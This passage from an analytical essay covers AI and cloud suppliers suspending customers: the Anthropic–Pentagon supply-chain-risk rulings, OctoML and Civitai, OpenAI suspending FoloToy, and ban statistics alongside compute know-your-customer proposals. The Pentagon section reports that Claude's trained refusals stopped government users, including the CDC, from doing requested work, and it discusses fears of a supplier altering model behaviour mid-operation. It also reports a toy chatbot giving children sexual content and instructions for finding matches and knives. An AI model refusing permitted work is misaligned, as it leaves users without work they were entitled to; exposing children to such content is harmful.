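The early rulings also differed. On 26 March, Lin blocked all the measures before her. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, but called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. It gave more weight to the danger of judges managing the military's AI purchases during a war.

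### The California ruling

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Her main evidence was a four-page memo in which Michael gave the government's reasons for the designation. He dated it 2 March, three days after the announcements by Trump and Hegseth, and wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because the company was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought officials would not have kept negotiating with a company they believed might sabotage them. By April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

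The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term in private. The timing partly supports this, because Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied the threat to the contract. But Amodei had been arguing for limits in public since January. A private refusal also would not explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from buying Claude for unrelated civilian work.

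Lin then rejected the technical argument in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before using. The two prohibitions were therefore only promises in a contract, and Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon kept them.

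The government's fallback argument was that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery. Lin found no evidence that it would, and did not think a supplier that openly insisted on its contract terms was an "adversary". She also found that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before it acted.

Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That is a good argument for dropping Anthropic as a supplier, but it does little to justify the wider ban.

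### The appeals court: control over a model as a security risk

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, based the decision on Anthropic's control over how it trains Claude. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), he reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and to follow a written set of values.
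2. Those restrictions had, more than once, stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
3. A dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as intended.
4. Anthropic could therefore enforce its contract terms by training them into a future model, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage".

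This had to fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Katsas decided that to "manipulate" a product can mean to arrange or control it, without any bad motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on this reading, what matters legally is what a supplier does to a product, not why. A safety restriction can count even if the supplier adds it openly and means well.

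The worry is sensible, because a commander who can't predict when a model will refuse has good reason to buy a different one, and testing may miss a refusal that occurs only in rare conditions. But the incidents behind the worry look minor in Lin's account. In one, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use while speaking to a Pentagon software supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

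The reasoning is also hard to limit to Anthropic. Every developer controls how it trains its models, and most train them to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If control over training is enough to justify a designation, the Defense Secretary could probably designate any AI company whose terms he disliked, provided he found that no milder measure would work.

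The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. It found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object, although both came after the ban took effect. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

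### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress had passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). At the hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*).

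Henderson's reading seems better, because in a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, "otherwise manipulate" more naturally means something similarly hostile. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority does have a reasonable textual answer. This law refers to "any person", while the one in the California case refers to "an adversary", so Congress may have wanted the newer law to reach further. Henderson's reading would still let the Pentagon stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

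Both courts could be right about the definition of a supply-chain risk, because they applied different laws. That doesn't account for their disagreement over free speech, since they looked at largely the same events and reached opposite conclusions about the government's motive. The California case did, though, include Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which look much more like punishment than a decision about what the Pentagon should buy.

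On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split between the two courts also makes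 a rehearing more likely.

Unless the full court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and contractors can't use it for Pentagon work. Contractors can still use it for other customers. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with most other agencies.

### Who needed whom

Microsoft and Anthropic each limited a military customer's use of their products without trying to cut it off entirely. Microsoft closed some subscriptions and kept selling others. Anthropic offered the Pentagon Claude for everything except two uses, and the Pentagon then dropped Anthropic as a supplier. In infrastructure-layer deplatforming, the supplier usually drops the customer, but the Pentagon dispute still began with a supplier's acceptable use policy, as Parler's did.

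Microsoft was in a stronger position than Anthropic because it ran the machines and could close the subscriptions itself. Israel also had no obvious way to damage the rest of Microsoft's business, while the Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's sales to other companies. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all those actions remained in force. A smaller supplier facing such losses might have dropped its restrictions.

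Unit 8200 and the Pentagon could both switch to other providers. Stored recordings are fairly easy to move, and Unit 8200 apparently needed only days. The Pentagon could buy models from OpenAI and others, but it needed longer to replace Claude, which it had built into classified systems. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months after he declared the company a security risk. This dependence gave Anthropic some bargaining power, though not enough to keep its two prohibitions.

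If a state can turn to other suppliers, one company's refusal has a limited effect on what the state can do. The refusal may still prevent some harm if the company is worried that its own product is unreliable. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets, keeping it out of autonomous weapons prevents its mistakes, though the benefit is smaller if the replacement is just as unreliable. Microsoft's objection wasn't technical, since Azure could evidently store the recordings. Its refusal kept Microsoft from taking part in the surveillance, but probably did little for the people whose calls Unit 8200 recorded.

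The D.C. Circuit's reasoning implies that if a supplier's power to interfere with a system is a security risk, a cloud company with a broad right to suspend service poses a more immediate risk than Anthropic did. Anthropic could not reach a model after delivering it, whereas Microsoft could and did switch off a military customer's storage and AI services while the customer was using them. A military that accepts this argument would want to run models on its own machines, or to buy cloud services only under contracts that limit the supplier's right to turn them off.

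## AI developers and businesses cut off by their model or cloud provider

Most businesses that use AI cannot negotiate limits on when a supplier can cut them off, though a government may be able to. They buy on standard terms, which often let the supplier suspend them immediately, as AWS's terms did with Parler. After outsiders published evidence of harm, OctoML dropped the image site Civitai in 2023 and OpenAI suspended the toymaker FoloToy in 2025. In 2026 the financial company Belo and the software host Railway lost service because automated systems had flagged their accounts, apparently by mistake. Anthropic also excludes companies because of who owns them, regardless of their conduct.

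### OctoML drops Civitai

Civitai is a site where people share AI models that turn text into images. Visitors can also run the models on the site. In 2023 its image generator depended on OctoML, which used AWS servers to generate images from users' prompts.

On 5 December 2023 the news site 404 Media published an investigation that drew on OctoML's internal messages. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reports that OctoML already knew some of Civitai's users were making pornographic images of children, and of real people without their consent. OctoML executives had said that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". 404 Media's reporters also saw prompts in which users tried to make such images.

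OctoML at first indicated it would keep Civitai as a customer, and added a filter that blocked all sexual images. Civitai's staff told users that they had heard about the filter only hours earlier and that it would probably block harmless pictures too. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that by Saturday 9 December OctoML had ended the relationship, citing its commitment to "the safe and responsible use of AI".

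OctoML had a stronger reason to act than a web host usually does, because its service was generating the images rather than storing files someone else had made. It could also see each prompt and picture, so it could block some and allow others. But OctoML knew about the problem before the investigation came out, so publicity seems to have changed its mind. Publicity probably also changed Cloudflare's mind about 8chan.

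Civitai was also changing its rules that week. On the day of the report, it began responding to prompts with a sexual or otherwise mature theme by automatically adding a component that steers the model away from drawing children. By that evening it had applied the component to more than 1.4 million images. That is a lot for a site whose chief executive had argued that less than 20% of its content was "PG-13 or above", though the trigger words may have been very broad. Civitai also blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, but 404 Media could still make sexual images of other celebrities.

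OctoML did not publicly explain why its filter and Civitai's changes were not enough. It may have doubted that they would work or wanted to distance itself from the scandal. There is also no public sign of what Amazon thought, although the images came from its servers.

Civitai told its users to complain to OctoML and started looking for another supplier. By Saturday morning it said it had found a possible replacement and that sexual images might return the next day. The site was still running in May 2025, when it lost its credit card processor and users could no longer buy its currency with a card or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. By then 404 Media had repeatedly reported that people were using the site to make sexual content without the subjects' consent, so OctoML's departure had evidently not ended the abuse.

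### OpenAI suspends the maker of a teddy bear

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of four toys with built-in chatbots. The researchers found that one of them, a talking bear called Kumma made by the Singapore company FoloToy, would discuss sexual topics at length and bring up new ones unprompted (Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*). When the researchers mentioned "kink", Kumma explained it in detail and asked about the user's own preferences, according to AFP. The National (2025) reported that Kumma also gave detailed instructions for lighting a match.

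OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). The policies forbid developers from using OpenAI's models to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its toys while it carried out a safety audit, Futurism reported.

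The evidence was good because the researchers had talked to the toy themselves, and anyone who bought one could try to repeat the test. But OpenAI was not responsible for everything they found, because Kumma's owners could choose between several models. The sexual conversations came from tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In other tests, Kumma used a model from the French company Mistral and told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and OpenAI could not stop those answers by suspending its own service.

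The suspension had an advantage over the halt in sales because OpenAI could affect bears that families already owned. A toy that relies on a provider's model needs access to it for every conversation.

It is unclear how long FoloToy was without OpenAI's models. For a time, FoloToy's website said that the bear used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy resumed sales before the end of November, after what it called a full week of review and testing. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that customers could then choose between two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Neither company answered when he asked whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension.

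PIRG asked OpenAI about FoloToy's access again for a follow-up report in March 2026. OpenAI said the access was still revoked, though FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 (Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*). The headline about restored access may therefore be wrong. FoloToy may have been advertising falsely, or it may have opened an account under another name. It might also have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which OpenAI could not switch off, though such a model would not be GPT-5.1.

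Getting a new account would have been easy for a banned developer. PIRG's researchers applied for developer access as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs software to detect harm to minors. That software might catch a banned developer's new product, but it would have to recognise the behaviour, because the account name wouldn't identify the developer.

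FoloToy said it had strengthened its filters and child-safety rules. It probably had more reason to cooperate than Kiwi Farms did, since parents will not buy a bear they think is dangerous. The bad press and the halt in sales might have produced the same changes on their own, so it is hard to say how much difference OpenAI's suspension made.

### Anthropic excludes companies by ownership

Anthropic's terms had long barred customers in certain countries, including China, but companies from those countries were still buying access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, extended the ban to any organisation controlled by owners in those countries, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region.

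For example, a software firm in Singapore with a 60% owner in Beijing would lose access, while a locally owned competitor could keep it. A firm with a 40% owner in Beijing might also lose access, because Anthropic gives majority ownership as only one example of control.

Indirect ownership is harder to assess. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a start-up in London. Both are majority stakes, but the Beijing company's overall share of the start-up is 36%. Anthropic's announcement does not explain how to count such cases, though its emphasis on control suggests that the start-up would be barred from Anthropic's services.

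Anthropic argues that Chinese law can force a company to hand over data or help the intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. If so, a clean record is little reassurance, because the owner could still be forced to act later. The argument is reasonable for a Chinese state contractor's subsidiary but much weaker for a small Chinese-owned firm that uses Claude to answer customers' emails, and the rule treats both alike. FoloToy could try to fix its bear, but a company excluded for its ownership would have to change owners to regain access.

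Anthropic also said it was worried that these companies would train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, and then compete with American developers. Earlier that year, it had cut off the coding tool Windsurf for competitive reasons. A customer can't easily tell how much of the ownership rule is about security and how much is about competition.

Anthropic's restriction on Chinese-owned companies was new because it applied even outside China. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described it too broadly as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. OpenAI's products were already unavailable there, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted. Anthropic did not name the companies affected, so outsiders cannot tell how many lost access or which providers they switched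 to.

In October 2026 some individual users also said on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had banned them after they proved their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it uses identity checks for security and compliance, but had not confirmed that nationality was the reason for the bans. These reports come from the users themselves, and some of the bans may have had other causes. A rule based on nationality would go further than Anthropic's published rule, which is based on customers' location and ownership.

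### Belo loses Claude for most of a day

OctoML and OpenAI acted after outsiders published evidence. Anthropic suspended Belo based on signals from its own monitoring, which nobody outside the company has seen.

On 18 April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to staff at Belo, a Latin American app for international transfers, currency exchange and prepaid cards. In an email quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic wrote that automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that violated its usage policy, and that its team had reviewed them. Anthropic did not identify the signals or the rule. Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, said the company had received no warning and could appeal only through a Google Form.

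Molina complained on X, and the post went viral. More than 15 hours later, Anthropic restored the accounts and apologised. Molina wrote that the ban was apparently a false positive and added that "Twitter is a service", suggesting that publicity had worked better than the appeal form. That is plausible, but Anthropic's email referred to the appeal, and it is unclear how long a company without a viral post would have waited.

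The most troubling detail is that Anthropic suspended the whole company even though, by its own account, its staff had checked the signals. People often propose this kind of human review as the remedy for automated mistakes. The reviewers may have checked only whether the software had worked as designed. Or one employee may really have broken a rule, and the mistake was to suspend the other 60 as well. Anthropic has not publicly explained which happened.

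The suspension disrupted Belo's internal work, and there is no report that the app's customers lost service. Staff lost their conversation histories and the connections they had built between Claude and other software. They also had access to Google's Gemini, but in posts reported by Mint, Molina said this was only a partial solution because the histories and connected processes would not move with them. Using two AI suppliers also means paying for both and training staff on both. Molina still concluded that a company should not depend on a single AI supplier, and he planned to move software development to OpenAI's Codex if the problem continued.

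### Google Cloud suspends Railway

Railway runs software for other companies and had about three million users. It used its own machines as well as machines rented from AWS and Google Cloud. On the evening of 19 May 2026, Google suspended Railway's main account. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives Railway's version of what followed.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
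| 22:19 | Engineers discover that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:29 | Google restores access, but the machines remain stopped |
| 22:35 | Customers' software on AWS and on Railway's own machines starts to become unreachable |
| 23:54 | All the disks are available again |
| 01:38 | The network carries traffic again |
| 04:00 | Railway confirms that its dashboard and API work |
| 06:14 | Railway moves from recovery to monitoring |

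The suspension probably lasted close to 20 minutes. Railway says it began at 22:20, which would make it nine minutes long, but its engineers had seen failures since 22:10 and had identified the cause by 22:19. Recovery took about eight hours because what had been running on the account did not restart when Google restored it. Railway had to bring back disks, machines and networking separately, then work through a queue of delayed jobs.

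Railway's other suppliers didn't protect it either. Its network relied on servers on Google Cloud for a directory of where each customer's software was running. The rest of the network kept a temporary copy, but once that expired, visitors got error messages when they tried to reach software that was still running normally on AWS. The dashboard was down too, so customers couldn't retrieve their database backups. One customer said it had made an emergency move to Microsoft's Azure, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026).

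The two companies' accounts of the warning differ. Railway says Google's automated action affected many accounts and that Google contacted no customers individually beforehand. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports that Google had found a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users that they might be locked out. Google may have warned only the customers in whose accounts it had found mining. Since Railway runs other people's software, one of its users could have been mining, but neither company has said so. Google had given no public explanation when InfoQ reported on the outage. The quick reversal supports Railway's claim that the suspension was a mistake.

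Large customers usually get a notice and time to fix a breach. Railway reportedly spent more than $10 million a year with Google, but still lost access to its account in an automated sweep. Being a large customer may have helped it get the account back, because it could call its own account manager. A Railway engineer complained that Google took nearly an hour to engage, but Google restored access well before that, so he may have meant help with the recovery.

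Railway accepted responsibility for depending so heavily on one supplier. It plans to keep Google Cloud only as a backup and to spread its databases across clouds so that the service can survive suddenly losing any one of them. That should help against another mistaken suspension, but it would not have helped Parler, which had trouble finding any large supplier that would take it.

### A coding tool and the rest of a Google account

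Google's Antigravity is a program in which AI agents write software. In February 2026 Google suspended customers, some paying up to $250 a month, who had connected it to outside agent tools such as OpenClaw. It left their other Google services alone. According to Techzine's *Google grijpt in bij zwaar gebruik van Antigravity en Gemini*, Google said the tools put far more load on its machines than it had designed or priced the service for. The customers replied that they had stayed within their paid limits and that the terms did not clearly forbid what they were doing. Google had a capacity problem, but it could have slowed these users or blocked the outside tools instead of suspending them.

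That November, some developers reported losing much more. One said on a Google forum that his personal account stopped working after he signed in to Antigravity from a virtual machine. *Google банит вайбкодеров* (2026) describes another who lost access after installing the tool on two computers and changing his region settings. On 29 November a developer called Noah wrote that Google had disabled his account before he could send the identity documents Antigravity had requested. A Google account can hold years of email, photos and files, so the post alarmed people who used the same account for coding.

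Google said the next day that it had made a mistake unrelated to Noah's use of AI. Software that looks for hijacked accounts had wrongly flagged him, according to the statement in NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?*. Noah agreed, and thought that the account's long inactivity, followed by a gift linked to a trial, had triggered the fraud checks (ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026)). This explanation is convincing in Noah's case, but Google's statement did not address the forum users.

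Google then changed Antigravity's terms. The old terms allowed it to suspend a user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts" (Gemini CLI is another coding tool). Under the new terms, a suspension affects only access to Antigravity, users can appeal, and Google promises "no impact on your broader Google account" (Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*). Google also explicitly permitted several uses of outside tools, which should prevent some disputes like February's.

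The promise is useful, but it would not have helped Noah, because it applies when someone breaks Antigravity's rules and Google says he hadn't. Google's security software can still lock a whole account. For those cases, Google promised to make fewer mistakes and to use text-message checks more widely, so that more people can unlock their accounts themselves.

### Anthropic's warnings and appeals

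Google says it normally warns users of Gemini and Antigravity before disabling either service for a violation. Under Anthropic's usage policy, in force since 12 November 2026, a warning is only one of the steps the company may take when it suspects a violation, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*. The updated policy also forbids sustained, pointless cruelty towards Claude. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that Anthropic told users the ban covers only extreme cases, and that the company's main response is to let Claude end the conversation.

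According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a banned user can appeal by logging in and filling in a form. They can usually export their data, though Anthropic may restrict what is available depending on the violation. If Anthropic has put an entire organisation on hold because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review. This option could have helped Belo's staff. Anthropic gives no deadline for a decision and warns that it is currently responding more slowly than usual.

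Anthropic warns businesses that build on Claude through its API when bad behaviour across their whole account reaches a threshold. Anthropic does not specify on its page whether that threshold is a fixed number of violations or a percentage. Any company with a million users will have some who misuse its product, so under a fixed number, a large, well-run company could reach the threshold before a small, careless one. Under a percentage, the small company would be at greater risk.

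### How many bans are mistakes?

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The figure for the second half of 2025 was 1.45 million, according to the developer blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many.

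| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal in each of these periods, but in 2026 the appeals succeeded roughly three times as often. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have become more willing to correct them. The percentages are approximate because Anthropic probably decided some appeals in a later period than it received them.

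The number of mistaken bans could be anywhere in a very wide range. The 42,000 successful appeals, about 0.4% of the bans, probably understate it, because some innocent people give up and some reviewers get it wrong. Applying the 11% success rate for appeals to all the bans would give about 1.2 million mistakes in six months, but it would be wrong to assume that people who didn't appeal were as likely to be innocent as those who did. Someone running hundreds of fake accounts, for example, has little reason to appeal.

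The totals are even less informative about businesses, because Anthropic does not separate companies from individuals, or fraud and unsupported locations from dangerous uses of the model. Belo's suspension may count as one overturned ban or as more than 60. There is also no figure for how long people waited, which matters to a company that can't work in the meantime. Google called its false positives "rare" in its statement about Noah but gave no number.

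## Proposals to make AI suppliers screen customers, and proposals to make them serve everyone

When Anthropic suspended Belo and Google suspended Railway, each supplier had written the rule it applied, and each handled the customer's complaint itself. Some policy researchers want the law to govern part of this process, but they disagree about which mistake matters more. Some fear that suppliers will serve dangerous customers, so they want compute providers to check who is renting large amounts of computing power. Others want model providers to treat similar customers alike, because they fear that suppliers will drop customers for selfish reasons.

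### Compute providers as enforcers

Governments already make some private companies police their customers. Airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks must keep records and block illegal transfers. Heim and colleagues think compute providers could do similar work for AI. A developer training one of the most powerful models needs thousands of chips in one place, and few companies can supply them, so a regulator could reach most such developers through those companies.

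They propose four jobs for these providers:

- **Security:** protect data centres so that thieves can't steal trained models.
- **Record keeping:** store information about who used how much computing, which investigators could consult after an accident.
- **Verification:** check customers' identities and some of their claims, such as whether a customer that says it is training several small models is really training one large one.
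- **Enforcement:** restrict customers that break the rules. A provider might, for example, refuse to start a large training run until the developer shows that it has notified the government.

If the law required a cut-off, the government would decide who may use computing at a given scale, and the provider would carry out the decision. Heim and colleagues want any such power to come with a process for appeal and correction. But they also encourage providers to add AI safety rules to their own terms and enforce them without waiting for a government. A developer cut off under those terms would be in much the same position as Parler, with little protection beyond its contract.

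The plan relies on compute providers to police their customers honestly, although several have invested billions in AI developers. Heim and colleagues worry that a provider would help a partner hide a violation, and they suggest outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. A cloud company that sells its own models could also use a safety check to delay a rival's training run.

### Identity checks above a threshold

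Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had already worked out the identity checks in more detail. Banks call such checks "know your customer". The scheme for computing would work roughly as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold, measured in the total number of calculations a customer's chips perform.
2. The provider tracks each large customer's use, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
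3. Before the customer crosses it, the provider verifies the company's registration, its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it.
4. The provider compares the customer with warning signs chosen by the government, such as unexplained funding or strong links to a country of concern, and reports any match.
5. A customer that reaches the threshold without completing the checks loses access. The government can also order the provider to pause or stop serving a customer that violates the scheme.

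A warning sign normally leads to a report, and officials then decide what to do. This is sensible because many honest companies have foreign directors or investors who value their privacy.

Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Only a handful of models would have met it then, and a company that could spend an estimated $50 million on training could afford the paperwork. The same threshold would cover many more customers now. Egan and Heim expected this and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly.

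Egan and Heim also took warnings from banking. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers began splitting large sums into smaller ones. An AI developer could likewise divide its work among several compute providers. The providers could catch this by comparing records, but competition law may limit what rivals can tell one another, so they want the government to publish guidance.

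Banks also largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Egan and Heim conclude that penalties must be large enough to matter. But a compute provider that fears a large penalty may refuse any customer it has doubts about, as Cloudflare did when it dropped Switter over an unclear law. Lawful customers would be safer if the scheme protected providers from punishment for continuing to serve customers they had reported as suspicious, provided they followed the regulator's instructions.

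### What a provider can measure without reading the work

A compute provider can estimate a customer's total use from its billing records:

calculations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed used × time

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A customer running 40,000 of them for 90 days at 34% of peak speed would perform about 10²⁶ calculations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Heim and colleagues estimate that it would take closer to 60,000 chips. A provider would notice an order of either size.

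The total is only an upper limit on the size of any one model, because the customer may have split the work among several. The power and traffic readings that providers already collect can narrow this down. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet, whereas a model answering the public's questions has to send its answers out.

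The provider could not learn from any of this whether a model was being trained to design vaccines or toxins. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses protected areas inside chips, will eventually let a customer prove one fact, such as that it ran a required safety test, without revealing anything else, so that providers would not have to read customers' files. In 2024 these methods were not ready for regular use.

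Their proposal also leaves out model providers, so it would not tell the companies that do see prompts when to cut anyone off.

### The stalled American rule on cloud customers

The United States nearly adopted part of this approach. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting servers under false names. President Biden's 2023 order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained very large AI models. Commerce combined the two requirements in a proposed rule on 29 January 2024 (Justia, 2024).

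Besides having cloud companies collect the documents, the rule would have let Commerce prohibit or restrict cloud access for particular foreign customers or for customers in particular countries, according to National Law Review. It would not have covered American customers, although an American developer could just as easily produce a dangerous model.

The proposal was broader than Egan and Heim's in that it required identity checks on every foreign customer, however small. Critics said these checks would do little against hackers, threaten privacy and make American providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues avoided defending the idea and concentrated on the largest users.

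Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the reporting duty but left Trump's 2021 order in place. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A different rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, does make suppliers screen customers. The United States already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies that are based in China or certain other countries, or have owners there.

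The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed used in export rules. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a leading developer uses. The threshold also measures the computing power available at one time, whereas Egan and Heim would have counted the total computing used.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowing" includes being aware that something is highly probable. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the restricted countries. If the data centre won't answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers a customer that trains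 models for a restricted company, so a data centre may have to ask about its customers' customers.

The Commerce Department decides whether to grant a licence, mostly on evidence of where a company is based and who owns it. A Chinese-owned hospital group could be refused even if nobody suspects it of misuse, much as Anthropic's ownership rule excludes companies regardless of their conduct. Some data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, though it is unclear which arrangements qualify, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Data centres that miss the deadline may have to cut customers off.

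The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce's export bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, Latham & Watkins reported, but it had not become law when Commerce issued the rule. In a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025), supporters of the bill said the bureau had "no authority to require a license" for remote access. A company challenging the rule would surely quote that statement. The government could answer that the rule mainly regulates the export of chips, which the bureau has long controlled, and only takes account of what happens to them afterwards.

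### Anthropic cuts off Windsurf

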